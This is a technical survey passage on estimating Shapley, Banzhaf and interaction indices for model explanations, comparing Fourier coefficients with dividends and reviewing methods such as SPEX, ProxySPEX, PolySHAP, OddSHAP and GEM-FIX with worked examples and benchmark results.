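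Because of the averaging, b(T) includes part of every larger interaction that contains T. In the unanimity game of {1,2,3}, only the triple has a nonzero dividend, but all eight Fourier coefficients are 1/8 or −1/8. A nonzero b(12) therefore does not show that features 1 and 2 interact when feature 3 is absent.

Conversely, a parity function of ten features has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient but 1,024 nonzero dividends, the largest of which is 1,024. Describing a model takes fewer dividends than Fourier coefficients if its output requires several features together, but more if its output flips whenever any of several features changes.

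Averaging makes Fourier coefficients less sensitive than dividends to errors in v. Suppose there are ten features and the errors in v's 1,024 values are independent and similar in size. A triple's Banzhaf interaction index uses all of these values and has a quarter of the error of a single value, while the triple's dividend has about 2.8 times the error of a single value.

### Shapley values need only the odd coefficients

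The Shapley axioms determine the values of a parity function just as they do for a unanimity game: features outside T get zero, and the members of T share the total equally. That total is (−1)^|T| − 1, which is −2 if T has an odd number of members and 0 if it has an even number. By linearity, the Shapley value of any game is

φ_i = −2 × Σ b(T) / |T|,

where the sum runs over the odd-sized sets T that contain i. (A summary table in *SPEX* omits the factor −2, but the derivation in its appendix includes it.) This is equal division again, with −2b(T) in place of the dividend. In the example:

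- φ_1 = −2 × (−2.25 − 0.75/3) = 5
- φ_2 = −2 × (−1.75 − 0.75/3) = 4
- φ_3 = −2 × (−1.25 − 0.75/3) = 3

The coefficients of even-sized sets, such as pairs and sets of four, have no effect on the Shapley value φ_i. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues prove this without Fourier coefficients in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026). In the formula for φ_i, the value of a set and the value of its complement have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so φ_i depends only on the differences v(S) − v(N \ S). Their estimator, OddSHAP, therefore fits only odd-order coefficients.

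This makes it easy to change a game without changing its Shapley values. In the example, {1} and {2,3} are complements and are both worth 4. Raising both to 9 leaves their difference at zero:

| S | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S), original | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| v(S), changed | 9 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| m(S), original | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
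| m(S), changed | 9 | 2 | 0 | −7 | −5 | 7 | 6 |
| b(S), original | −2.25 | −1.75 | −1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| b(S), changed | −2.25 | −1.75 | −1.25 | −1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.75 |

The Shapley values are 5, 4 and 3 in both games. In the changed game, feature 1 alone has value 9, and adding either of the other features lowers the value to 4. The dividends of feature 1 and of all three pairs change, but the only Fourier coefficients that change are b(∅) and those of the pairs.

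The same fact explains why two features get the same Shapley values whether both are needed or either one is enough. In both games, b(1) and b(2) are −1/4, but the pair's coefficient is 1/4 if both features are needed and −1/4 if either one is enough.

Shapley values don't depend on even-order coefficients, and they also leave out changes in odd-order coefficients that offset each other. In the example, raising b(123) by 3 and lowering each of b(1), b(2) and b(3) by 1 leaves the Shapley values unchanged. With ten features, the games in which every Shapley value is zero form a space of dimension 1,013. Even-order coefficients account for 511 of these dimensions, and offsetting odd-order coefficients account for the other 502.

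### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value of a feature is its average marginal contribution when every subset of the other features counts equally. John Banzhaf proposed it in the 1960s as a measure of voting power. Feature 1 adds 4, 2, 4 and 8 to the values of the four subsets of features 2 and 3, so its Banzhaf value is 4.5. Features 2 and 3 have Banzhaf values of 3.5 and 2.5. Since b(i) is half the average value without feature i minus half the average value with it, the Banzhaf value is −2b(i), which is the first term of the Fourier formula for the Shapley value.

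Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, write both values as weighted sums of dividends. The Banzhaf value replaces the Shapley share of 1/|S| with 1/2^(|S|−1):

| Number of features in S | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley weight | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Banzhaf weight | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/512 |

Each weight is the probability that the other members of S are already present when feature i joins. For the Banzhaf value, each of those members is present with probability 1/2.

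The two values therefore always agree if no set of three or more features has a dividend. In the example they differ by 6 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 0.5 for every feature. In general they agree for feature i exactly when

Σ b(T) / |T| = 0, over all odd-sized sets T that contain i and have at least three members.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values can agree even when there are large interactions. For example, if there are four features, each triple has a dividend of 1 and the full set has a dividend of −2, then all the third-order Fourier coefficients are zero, so the two values agree.

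Banzhaf values are not efficient. In the example they add up to 10.5 instead of 12, and in the unanimity game of ten features they add up to only about 0.02. This makes them unsuitable for dividing a prediction among its features. They instead satisfy what Tsai and colleagues call 2-efficiency. If two features are merged so that they always enter together, the value of the merged feature is the sum of their separate values. In the example, the merged feature {1,2} has a value of 8 under both rules. The separate Banzhaf values also add up to 8 (4.5 + 3.5), but the separate Shapley values add up to 9.

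### The unweighted fit and Faith-Banzhaf

Like Shapley values, Banzhaf values solve a least-squares problem, but one in which every set has the same weight and the constant is free. Under equal weights the parity functions are uncorrelated, so the best linear fit keeps b(∅) and the single-feature coefficients and drops the rest. For the example it is

−1.5 + 4.5z_1 + 3.5z_2 + 2.5z_3.

Its squared errors add up to 22, compared with 64 for the Shapley values, but it predicts −1.5 for the empty set and 9 for the full set.

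Faith-Banzhaf extends this fit to sets of up to k features. Tsai and colleagues prove that, for three or more features, it is the only best-fit index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and the extension of 2-efficiency to sets. In Fourier terms, one drops every coefficient of order above k and converts the rest into dividends:

FB_k(S) = (−2)^|S| × Σ b(T),

where the sum runs over the sets T that contain S and have at most k features. Sets with exactly k features get their Banzhaf interaction index. At order two, the pairs in the example get 1, 3 and 5, as they do under Faith-Shap, and the single features get 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The constant is 0.75.

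The table compares these approximations. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of v across all subsets, so an exact fit scores 1 and a constant equal to the average of v scores 0.

| Approximation of the example | Sum of squared errors | R² | Prediction for the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 64 | 0.36 | 12 |
| Banzhaf values with a constant | 22 | 0.78 | 9 |
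| Faith-Shap, order two | 6 | 0.94 | 12 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, order two | 4.5 | 0.95 | 11.25 |

Dividing the order-two Faith-Banzhaf coefficients equally among the features in each set gives the Banzhaf values, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5. For a general maximum order k, feature i receives −2 times the sum of b(T)/|T| over the odd-sized sets T of at most k features that contain i. This is the Banzhaf value when k is one or two, and the Shapley value when k = d.

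### SPEX: searching for large coefficients

A text of 1,000 words has 2^1000 Fourier coefficients, and even the pairs alone number 499,500. SPEX (Spectral Explainer), the method of Kang and colleagues, relies on most of the coefficients being close to zero. It looks for the large ones without listing all the candidates:

1. It runs the model on 256 masked versions of the input, chosen so that their Fourier transform sorts all the coefficients into 256 groups and gives the sum of each group. If only a few hundred coefficients are large, many groups contain just one of them.
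2. It identifies the large coefficient in a group by repeating the runs with a fixed set P of features flipped, so that masked features become visible and visible ones become masked. This reverses the sign of b(T) if P contains an odd number of T's members. The sets P come from an error-correcting code, so the pattern of signs can identify T even when the smaller coefficients in the group reverse some of the signs.
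3. It uses three different groupings. When it finds a coefficient in one grouping, it subtracts it from the other two, which can leave another large coefficient alone in its group. It repeats this until it finds no more.

For an input of 1,000 words, SPEX uses 55 sets P and the original masks, so one explanation requires 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs of the model. The code in these experiments can identify sets of up to about five features.

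Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A small language model, DistilBERT, classified 160 film reviews, with words as features. A Llama model with three billion parameters answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 from DROP, which require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP, and v measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. The R² scores come from 10,000 random masks per input, and the two Faith columns use the highest order that was feasible:

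| Task and input size | SPEX | Banzhaf | Faith-Banzhaf | SHAP | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 0.82 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | | −17.31 | |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | | −0.31 | |
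| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | | −0.23 | |

The very low SHAP scores are weak evidence about the quality of Shapley values. R² weights every subset equally, and Banzhaf values optimise this criterion. Shapley values instead give most weight to very small and very large subsets. These are rare among random masks, which almost always leave between 220 and 280 words of a 500-word review. Even exact Shapley values can score badly on R², as in the unanimity game of ten features, where they score about −280. Estimation error may have lowered the SHAP scores further.

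SPEX and the Banzhaf methods are designed for the same criterion, so comparing them is more informative. On short inputs, SPEX and Faith-Banzhaf are about equally accurate. SPEX's main advantage is that it still works on inputs too long for Faith-Banzhaf, where it scores 0.04 to 0.24 higher than Banzhaf values.

SPEX's explanations are also short, averaging 82 coefficients for the longest reviews, which is fewer than the number of words. In *Learning to Understand*, it took a few thousand dividends to bring R² close to 1 for three models with about 20 features, whereas SPEX reached 0.97 with 209 Fourier coefficients on reviews of 16 to 31 words. The models and data differ, so this is only weak evidence that explanations need fewer Fourier coefficients than dividends. According to *SPEX*, the algorithm in *Learning to Understand* for finding large dividends fails in practice because it amplifies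 noise.

Human annotators have marked the sentences needed for each answer in HotpotQA, which allows a check that does not depend on R². The ten strongest interactions from SPEX matched these sentences better than those from third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, and SPEX needed fewer model runs. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest third-order interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. However, the annotations show which sentences a person needs, and a model might use others.

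Another test used a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative values to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

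For the Llama model, SPEX gave negative coefficients to many words in a closing remark about not having stretched. The remark is another reason not to pull the lever, so it should have made the correct answer easier. When Kang and colleagues deleted it, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%. The deletion is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o mini example because it tests the explanation by changing the input, but it confirms an effect of single words rather than an interaction.

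### ProxySPEX: fitting trees first

Tens of thousands of model runs per explanation are too many for large models. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by about a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a set has a large Fourier coefficient, the sets formed by removing one member usually do too. For 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, more than 80% of the sets formed this way from those with the largest coefficients were themselves among the sets with the largest coefficients.

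Boosted decision trees are good at learning such patterns from limited data. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, starting at the leaves. At a split on feature i, the coefficients without i are the averages of those from the two branches, and the coefficients with i are half the differences. If a tree has a single split and outputs 2 when the feature is absent and 8 when it is present, the coefficients are b(∅) = 5 and b(i) = −3. The method then keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit.

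This hierarchy is partly a consequence of the Fourier basis. In the unanimity game of {1,2,3}, every subset has a Fourier coefficient of the same size, although the features have no effect unless all three are present. The hierarchy is useful for finding interactions, but it does not show that a model builds large interactions from smaller ones.

Butler and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. Its R² was about 15 to 25% higher than that of LASSO, a linear fit that sets weak coefficients to zero. Removing the features it selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by single-feature methods. They left SHAP out of the comparison because of its negative scores in the SPEX experiments, so these results don't test Shapley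 values. (Their conversion table gives the Banzhaf interaction index as −2b(T) for every set. The correct factor is (−2)^|T|, so the pair {1,2} in the example has an index of 1, not −0.5.)

Running time fell about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the images, less than the number of model runs did. The method also depends on the trees fitting well. In a simulation with ten interactions of five features each and no smaller ones, the trees performed poorly.

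*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) rates SPEX as highly transferable because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs. However, the paper notes that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets and that the interactions it identifies are hard for researchers to interpret. It also finds no proof that the explanations lead to ways of improving a model's reasoning.

Butler and colleagues tested a possible practical use, choosing which attention heads to keep in a Llama model. They treated the 96 heads in three layers as features, with accuracy on 120 history questions as the value. ProxySPEX chose which heads to keep using 5,000 random subsets of them. On the 111 remaining questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen by LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. The advantage over LASSO suggests that interactions helped in choosing the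 heads, at least for this model and subject.

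## Estimating Shapley values by fitting subset coefficients

Subset coefficients can also be used to estimate Shapley values. To save model evaluations, an estimator fits the coefficients to only some of the values v(S), divides each coefficient equally among the features in its subset and keeps only the resulting Shapley values. Every v(S) has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula, so an exact calculation needs all 2^d values unless something else is known about v. In the three-feature example, raising v(12) alone by 3 would change the Shapley values from 5, 4 and 3 to 5.5, 4.5 and 2. At a millisecond per evaluation, evaluating every subset would take about 12 days for 30 features and about 36 million years for 60.

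### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, uses the fact that Shapley values are the best linear fit to v under the weights μ(S). It evaluates v for the empty set, the full set and a random sample of other subsets, choosing each with probability proportional to μ(S). It then finds the d coefficients that add up to v(N) − v(∅) and best fit the sampled values. Each evaluation helps estimate every feature's Shapley value, whereas a marginal contribution takes two evaluations and helps estimate only one feature's.

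Suppose the sample from the three-feature example contains only {1} and {2}. The fit gives feature 1 a value of 4, feature 2 a value of 2, and feature 3 the remaining 6. The true values are 5, 4 and 3. The fit credits feature 3 with everything the other two add in combination, because the sample contains no subset that would contradict this.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that the estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows. They could not prove that the estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average at any sample size, so they built an unbiased version. Over 250 runs on one prediction from census data, almost all of the error in both versions was random variation. The original varied much less, so they recommend it.

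*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) explains this difference. The variance of the unbiased version depends on the squared values v(S), while the variance of a regression estimate depends on the squared gaps between v and the fitted function. If v is linear, KernelSHAP is exact once the sample determines all the coefficients. A function that fits v more closely than a linear one should therefore give better estimates from the same sample.

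### PolySHAP

In *PolySHAP*, published in January 2026, Fumagalli and colleagues add interaction terms to the fit. The user chooses any collection of sets with two or more features. The method gives a coefficient c(S) to each of these sets and to each single feature, fits all the coefficients to the sampled values, and computes

φ_i = c(i) + Σ c(S) / |S|,

where the sum runs over the chosen sets that contain i. With all 2^d subsets and the weights μ(S), the result is exact for any choice of terms, as mentioned earlier.

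In the proof, each game is a point in a space with one axis per subset, where the weights μ(S) determine distances. Fitting a function to v means finding the closest point to v among functions of the chosen form that have the right total. Functions with interaction terms form a flat region, and linear functions, which are a special case, form a smaller flat region inside it. Dropping a perpendicular from v to the larger region, and then another from there to the smaller one, leads to the same point as dropping one from v directly to the smaller region. Similarly, the point on a line on the floor that is closest to a lamp is also the point on that line closest to the spot directly below the lamp.

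The fitted function and v therefore have the same best linear fit. Since the coefficients of this fit are the Shapley values, the two games have the same Shapley values. The fitted function is a sum of unanimity games, so dividing each coefficient equally among the features in its subset gives the Shapley values of both games.

The fitted coefficients are dividends of the fitted function, but generally not of v. In the earlier fit with {1,2} as the only pair, that pair has a coefficient of 5, although its dividend in v is −2. Adding the pair lowers the sum of squared errors from 64 to 39, but its coefficient is large because it also reflects interactions that the fit leaves out. The coefficients are therefore not a reliable guide to the interactions in v unless the omitted dividends are known to be negligible.

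When the fit uses a sample of subsets instead of all of them, the choice of terms changes the estimates. Adding terms can make the fit closer to v, but the sample must contain at least as many subsets as there are coefficients. For 101 features, a fit with every interaction up to order three has 171,801 coefficients.

### Sampling subsets in pairs

Covert and Lee also proposed sampling each subset S together with its complement, the set of all features not in S. This paired sampling improved the estimates considerably in practice, but they could only partly explain the improvement. For their unbiased version, they proved that pairing never increases the variance of certain sums in the calculation, and that it makes the Shapley estimates more precise if the game meets a further condition.

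In the three-feature example, suppose the sample pairs {1} with its complement {2,3}. The subset {1} is worth 4, which implies a value of 4 for feature 1. The complement is also worth 4, which leaves 12 − 4 = 8 for feature 1. Least squares averages the two and gives 6. The pair {2} and {1,3} likewise gives feature 2 a value of (2 + 8)/2 = 5, so feature 3 gets the remaining 1.

These estimates of 6, 5 and 1 are wrong only because of the three-way interaction. If the triple's dividend were 0 instead of 6, the same two pairs would give 3, 2 and 1, the exact Shapley values of that game, even though it contains pair interactions. Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that paired KernelSHAP is exact for every game without interactions among more than two features, provided the sample determines the fit.

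*PolySHAP* extends this result to all games. If the sample is paired and large enough to fit every pair coefficient, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as PolySHAP with all pairs. KernelSHAP needs less computation because it fits fewer coefficients. For 101 features, it fits 101 coefficients, while PolySHAP with all pairs fits 5,151. Fumagalli and colleagues also observed that third-order and fourth-order fits gave identical estimates, and conjectured that the same holds for every odd order and the next even one.

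In February 2026, in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli and colleagues proved the conjecture by splitting v into two parts:

v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(N \ S)) / 2 and v_even(S) = (v(S) + v(N \ S)) / 2.

The even part has the same value for a set and its complement, while the odd part changes sign. By the earlier Fourier formula, Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

A fitted function and its error also split into odd and even parts. If the error on S is a + b, with a from the odd part and b from the even part, the error on the complement is −a + b. The squares of these errors add up to 2a² + 2b² because the terms in ab cancel, so the odd and even parts are fitted independently. This works only if both sets are in the sample with equal weight, and μ(S) gives a set and its complement the same weight.

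Adding pairs to a linear fit changes only its even part. The product z_1z_2 is a linear combination of the parity functions 1, s_1, s_2 and s_1s_2. The linear fit already contains the first three, so the only new function is s_1s_2, which is even. Adding it can improve the fit to v but cannot change the Shapley estimates. The same holds whenever the order of the fit rises from an odd number to the next even one.

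The changed version of the example shows the benefit of pairing. In it, {1} and {2,3} are both worth 9 instead of 4, but the Shapley values stay the same. The paired estimates also stay at 6, 5 and 1. With only {1} and {2} in the sample, the estimates change from 4, 2 and 6 to 9, 2 and 1.

With pairing, then, interactions are worth adding only from order three, and how much they help depends on the model. In the *PolySHAP* experiments with paired samples, adding them cut the mean squared error by a factor of about 1,900 for a random forest that predicts property prices from 15 features. For a DistilBERT language model that classifies film reviews of 14 tokens, it cut the error by only a quarter.

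### OddSHAP

Since even terms are useless for this purpose, an estimator can leave them out and use the saved coefficients for more odd ones. The unanimity games are inconvenient for this, because each one has both an odd and an even part. Parity functions are purely odd or purely even, so OddSHAP uses them instead:

1. It samples subsets in pairs, with all subset sizes equally likely, and evaluates v for each.
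2. It fits boosted decision trees to these values and uses ProxySPEX to find the trees' largest odd-order Fourier coefficients.
3. It fits new coefficients for the single features and the selected odd sets to the differences v_odd(S), with the weights μ(S).
4. It converts the fitted coefficients into Shapley values with the Fourier formula.

The third step allows about one coefficient for every ten evaluations. With 60 features and 5,521 evaluations, there are 60 coefficients for single features and 493 for interactions, out of 34,220 possible triples and an even greater number of larger sets. If there are fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values.

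The trees only determine which terms enter the regression. A poor selection makes the fit less accurate for a given sample, but the projection argument still applies, and the result is exact when all subsets are used. The fitted coefficients again differ from those of v. If OddSHAP fitted only the single-feature terms in the three-feature example, using all subsets, their coefficients would be −2.5, −2 and −1.5, while the corresponding Fourier coefficients of v are −2.25, −1.75 and −1.25. Multiplying the fitted coefficients by −2 gives the Shapley values 5, 4 and 3.

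### GEM-FIX

*Unlocking the Game* (Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije, 2025) avoids choosing terms by including all of them in the fit. Its method, GEM-FIX, gives a coefficient to each of the 2^d − 1 non-empty sets of features. The sample is too small to determine that many coefficients, so the method adds a penalty on the sum of their squares. Among the many games that match the sampled values, the penalty favours the one with the smallest coefficients.

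The calculation never lists these coefficients. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the solution needs only one number α(S) for each sampled subset, including the full set. The coefficient of any set T is the sum of α(S) over the sampled subsets S that contain T. The Shapley estimates follow directly:

φ_i = Σ α(S) × (2^|S| − 1) / |S|,

where the sum runs over the sampled subsets that contain i. The numbers α(S) come from a system of linear equations with one equation per sampled subset, so the time to solve it grows with the cube of the sample size.

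With the same sample of {1} and {2} and a negligible penalty, GEM-FIX finds α(1) = 2.8, α(2) = 0.8 and α(123) = 1.2, which give Shapley estimates of 5.6, 3.6 and 2.8. These are much closer to the true values of 5, 4 and 3 than KernelSHAP's estimates of 4, 2 and 6 from the same evaluations. KernelSHAP assigned the unexplained 6 points to feature 3, while GEM-FIX spreads them evenly over the five sets about which the sample contains no separate information. Each set gets 1.2, although their true dividends are 0, −2, 0, 2 and 6, so poor estimates of the dividends can still give good Shapley estimates.

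In tests on random forests, GEM-FIX was more accurate than other Shapley estimators when samples were small, but the others improved faster as samples grew. This fits the example, because a preference for small coefficients matters most when there is little data.

GEM-FIX can also report interactions. In 120 simulated datasets with six known interactions each, it found 236 of 240 pairs, 228 of 240 triples and 160 of 240 sets of four. It also reported 94 interactions that were not there, often subsets or overlaps of real ones. Interactions are easier to recover in these simulations than in a model with many of them, because each dataset had only six.

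### When the fitted form is wrong

An estimator is consistent if it gives the exact Shapley values once the sample contains every subset. Most fitted functions cannot reproduce v exactly, so the estimator is consistent only if the residual, v minus the fitted function, has Shapley values of zero. KernelSHAP, PolySHAP and OddSHAP ensure this by using the weights μ(S) and fitting v exactly at the empty and full sets. Other weights generally do not give the Shapley values. For example, equal weights and a free constant give the Banzhaf values instead.

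The problem is clearer with decision trees. If we fit a tree with a single split to all eight values of the three-feature example, the best split is on feature 1, and the tree outputs 1.5 without that feature and 6 with it. The tree's Shapley values are 4.5, 0 and 0, and further evaluations can't correct them because the fit already uses all eight values.

Witter and colleagues solve this with a method they call RegressionMSR. Shapley values are linear, so for any fitted function f,

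φ_i(v) = φ_i(f) + φ_i(v − f).

The first term is the Shapley value of the fitted function, which is quick to compute exactly for trees. The method estimates the second term from the gaps v(S) − f(S) in the sample. In the example, the gaps have Shapley values of 0.5, 4 and 3, and adding them to the fitted function's Shapley values of 4.5, 0 and 0 gives 5, 4 and 3. A good fit leaves small gaps, which reduces the random error. For the weighted linear fit to the same sample, the correction is exactly zero, so KernelSHAP does not need one.

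Using the same subsets for the fit and the correction introduces bias, because the trees have already reduced the gaps on those subsets. To avoid this, one can divide the sample into parts and correct each fit with the part it did not use.

| Estimator | Exact once every subset is evaluated? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, PolySHAP, OddSHAP | Yes | The weights give the missed part Shapley values of zero |
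| Trees alone | Only if they reproduce v, or miss a part with Shapley values of zero | Nothing corrects the missed part |
| Trees with a correction | Yes | The correction adds the missed part's Shapley values |
| GEM-FIX | Yes, as the penalty shrinks to zero | The fitted form can represent every game |

Thies and colleagues apply the same correction to interactions in ProxySHAP, the tree-based method described earlier for the Shapley-Taylor index. ProxySHAP can also use a polynomial instead of trees. The polynomial's coefficients are its own dividends, so they are easy to convert into another index, but they approximate the dividends of v only as well as the polynomial fits v.

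For a sample of m subsets, the bound on the correction's variance scales as log(d)/m for single features and as d^(k−1)/m for interactions of order k ≥ 2, so going from 20 to 100 features multiplies the bound for triples by 25. When Thies and colleagues explained how the CLIP model matches images with captions, using about 60 to 72 features, the correction slowed the calculation roughly tenfold without improving the pair coefficients. Consistency guarantees an exact result at 2^d evaluations, but at a realistic sample size a small bias can be better than a noisy correction.

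### The OddSHAP benchmark

Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with ten other estimators on eight value functions with 14 to 101 features. Six of the functions came from boosted trees and two from neural networks, namely DistilBERT and a vision transformer that classifies images divided into 16 patches. For each function, the researchers explained 30 predictions, using about 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives the mean squared errors, in millionths, of five estimators. LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that samples all subset sizes equally often.

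| Value function | Features | OddSHAP | RegressionMSR | LeverageSHAP | PolySHAP, order three | Factorial design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 46 | 31 | 77 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Property prices | 15 | 0.51 | 13 | 340 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 13 | 10 | 35 | 38 | 530 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4.2 | 300 | 32 | 40 | 0.64 |
| Synthetic, independent features | 60 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 26 | | |
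| Synthetic, correlated features | 60 | 6.2 | 76 | 25 | | |
| Health survey | 79 | 58 | 240 | 620 | | |
| Crime rates | 101 | 130,000 | 560,000 | 750,000 | | |
| Average rank | | 1.50 | 2.62 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5.75 |

OddSHAP came second on the four smallest functions and first on the four largest, for an average rank of 1.50. RegressionMSR was next with 2.62. The last two columns have results for only four functions, so their average ranks are not fully comparable with the others.

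The benchmark also shows the value of consistency. Without the correction, the trees used in RegressionMSR had an average rank of 5.00. Adding it reduced their error on all eight functions. Even LeverageSHAP, which fits no interactions, ranked above the uncorrected trees.

In a separate test with 10,000 evaluations, adding interactions made OddSHAP at least six times as accurate as the same method without them, and 62 times as accurate on the breast cancer data. With too many interactions, the model began to fit noise and the advantage shrank. Paired samples also gave more accurate results than unpaired ones on every function tested, but this isn't guaranteed because pairing halves the number of independent observations.

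Six of the eight functions come from boosted trees, which OddSHAP also uses to choose its interactions, so the benchmark probably favours OddSHAP. On the two neural networks, RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP, but RegressionMSR also relies on trees. OddSHAP still had about 40% less error than LeverageSHAP on DistilBERT and over 60% less on the vision transformer, so its advantage over a linear fit is not limited to tree models.

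The last column shows a factorial design that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. It evaluates a fixed set of subsets, whose number grows with the square of d, and assumes that interactions of order five or more are zero. At comparable numbers of evaluations, it was more accurate than OddSHAP on four of the six tree models (property prices, breast cancer and the two synthetic datasets). In the table, OddSHAP is more accurate on property prices, probably because it could use more evaluations than the design's fixed number. On the neural networks, the design's error was about 35 times OddSHAP's for DistilBERT and about 40 times for the vision transformer.

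To find the reason, Fumagalli and colleagues used SPEX with 100,000 evaluations to estimate how the squared Fourier coefficients of each function are distributed over the orders. Almost none of the total was above order five in the tree models, but a substantial share was in DistilBERT and the vision transformer. Assuming a maximum order can therefore save many evaluations when the model is known to satisfy the assumption, as shallow trees do by construction, but it is risky for a neural network whose interactions nobody has measured.

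## Dividends read as concepts inside neural networks

OddSHAP and similar estimators fit subset coefficients only to obtain Shapley values, then discard the coefficients. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University considers the coefficients more informative than the Shapley values. The group claims that a trained network's dividends for a given input are mostly close to zero, and that the few large ones are the patterns the network uses. In the sentence "he is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" would have a large joint dividend if the network has learned that together they mean a beginner. On this view, a feature's Shapley value summarizes the patterns it belongs to by adding up its equal shares of their dividends.

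### What holds for any function

The group often cites a "universal matching" theorem, which states that for any masked version of the input, the dividends of the visible features and their combinations add up to the network's output. This is the inverse formula for dividends. It holds for any list of 2^d numbers, including the outputs of an untrained network, so it can't show that a network has learned concepts.

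Li and Zhang (2023) ask in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* whether dividends might be only a mathematical transformation. They look for four properties that the formula does not guarantee: few dividends should be large, the same sets should have large dividends for different inputs of a class, the same sets should have large dividends in different networks, and a set should usually push the output in the same direction.

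### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give conditions under which few dividends can be large. Let u(k) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets S of k features. The conditions are:

- No set with more than M features has a dividend, for some M below d.
- u(k) never falls as k grows, so on average the network is at least as confident when it sees more of the input.
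- Confidence does not collapse when features are missing: u(j) ≥ (j/k)^p × u(k) for all j ≤ k and some constant p.

The proof first uses the averages to find A(k), the sum of all dividends of order k. In the three-feature example, u is 2, 4 and 12 for one, two and three features, which gives sums of 6, 0 and 6. The conditions then limit how large A(k) can be: it grows at most like d^(p+δ), where δ is a correction term. Finally, let η(k) be A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the same dividends. The number of order-k dividends with an absolute value of at least τ is then at most

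|A(k)| / (τ × |η(k)|).

This grows much more slowly than 2^d unless η(k) is tiny. But the conditions place no useful lower limit on η(k), which depends on how much positive and negative dividends cancel. The pair dividends in the example, −2, 0 and 2, cancel completely, so η(2) = 0 and the formula gives no bound. Similarly, adding independent noise to every v(S) barely changes the averages but gives almost every set a nonzero dividend. The theorem therefore guarantees sparsity only when measurements show that cancellation is limited.

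Ren and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, with ten words per sentence as features. They counted a dividend as large if it was above 5% of the largest one.

| Model | Sentences meeting the second condition | Large dividends, out of 1,024 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

They set M to 9, so with ten words the first condition excluded only the dividend of the full set. Sentences that failed the second condition still had only 43 to 80 large dividends on average, which suggests that the theorem does not fully explain the sparsity.

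It is also unclear how useful the bound is for longer inputs. The group's later papers give its exponent as 0.9 to 1.2 (*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point*, 2024), 1.5 to 2, or 1.9 to 2.2. With 100 features, an exponent of 0.9 gives 63 and 2.2 gives about 25,000, before dividing by τ and η.

### Do the large dividends carry over?

Li and Zhang tested their four properties on networks for tabular data, images and three-dimensional shapes. Each input had about 20 to 80 large dividends. For each class of inputs, a list of 30 to 100 sets covered more than 60 to 80% of the large dividends. When a set had a large dividend for several inputs of the same class, the dividend usually had the same sign in more than 80% of them (the lowest possible share is 50%).

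Two networks trained for the same task shared 50 to 95% of their large dividends, and the overlap was higher for larger dividends. Randomly chosen sets overlapped by less than 5%. This baseline is too easy to beat if large dividends mostly belong to small sets, because there are few small sets. Random sets of matching sizes would be a fairer comparison.

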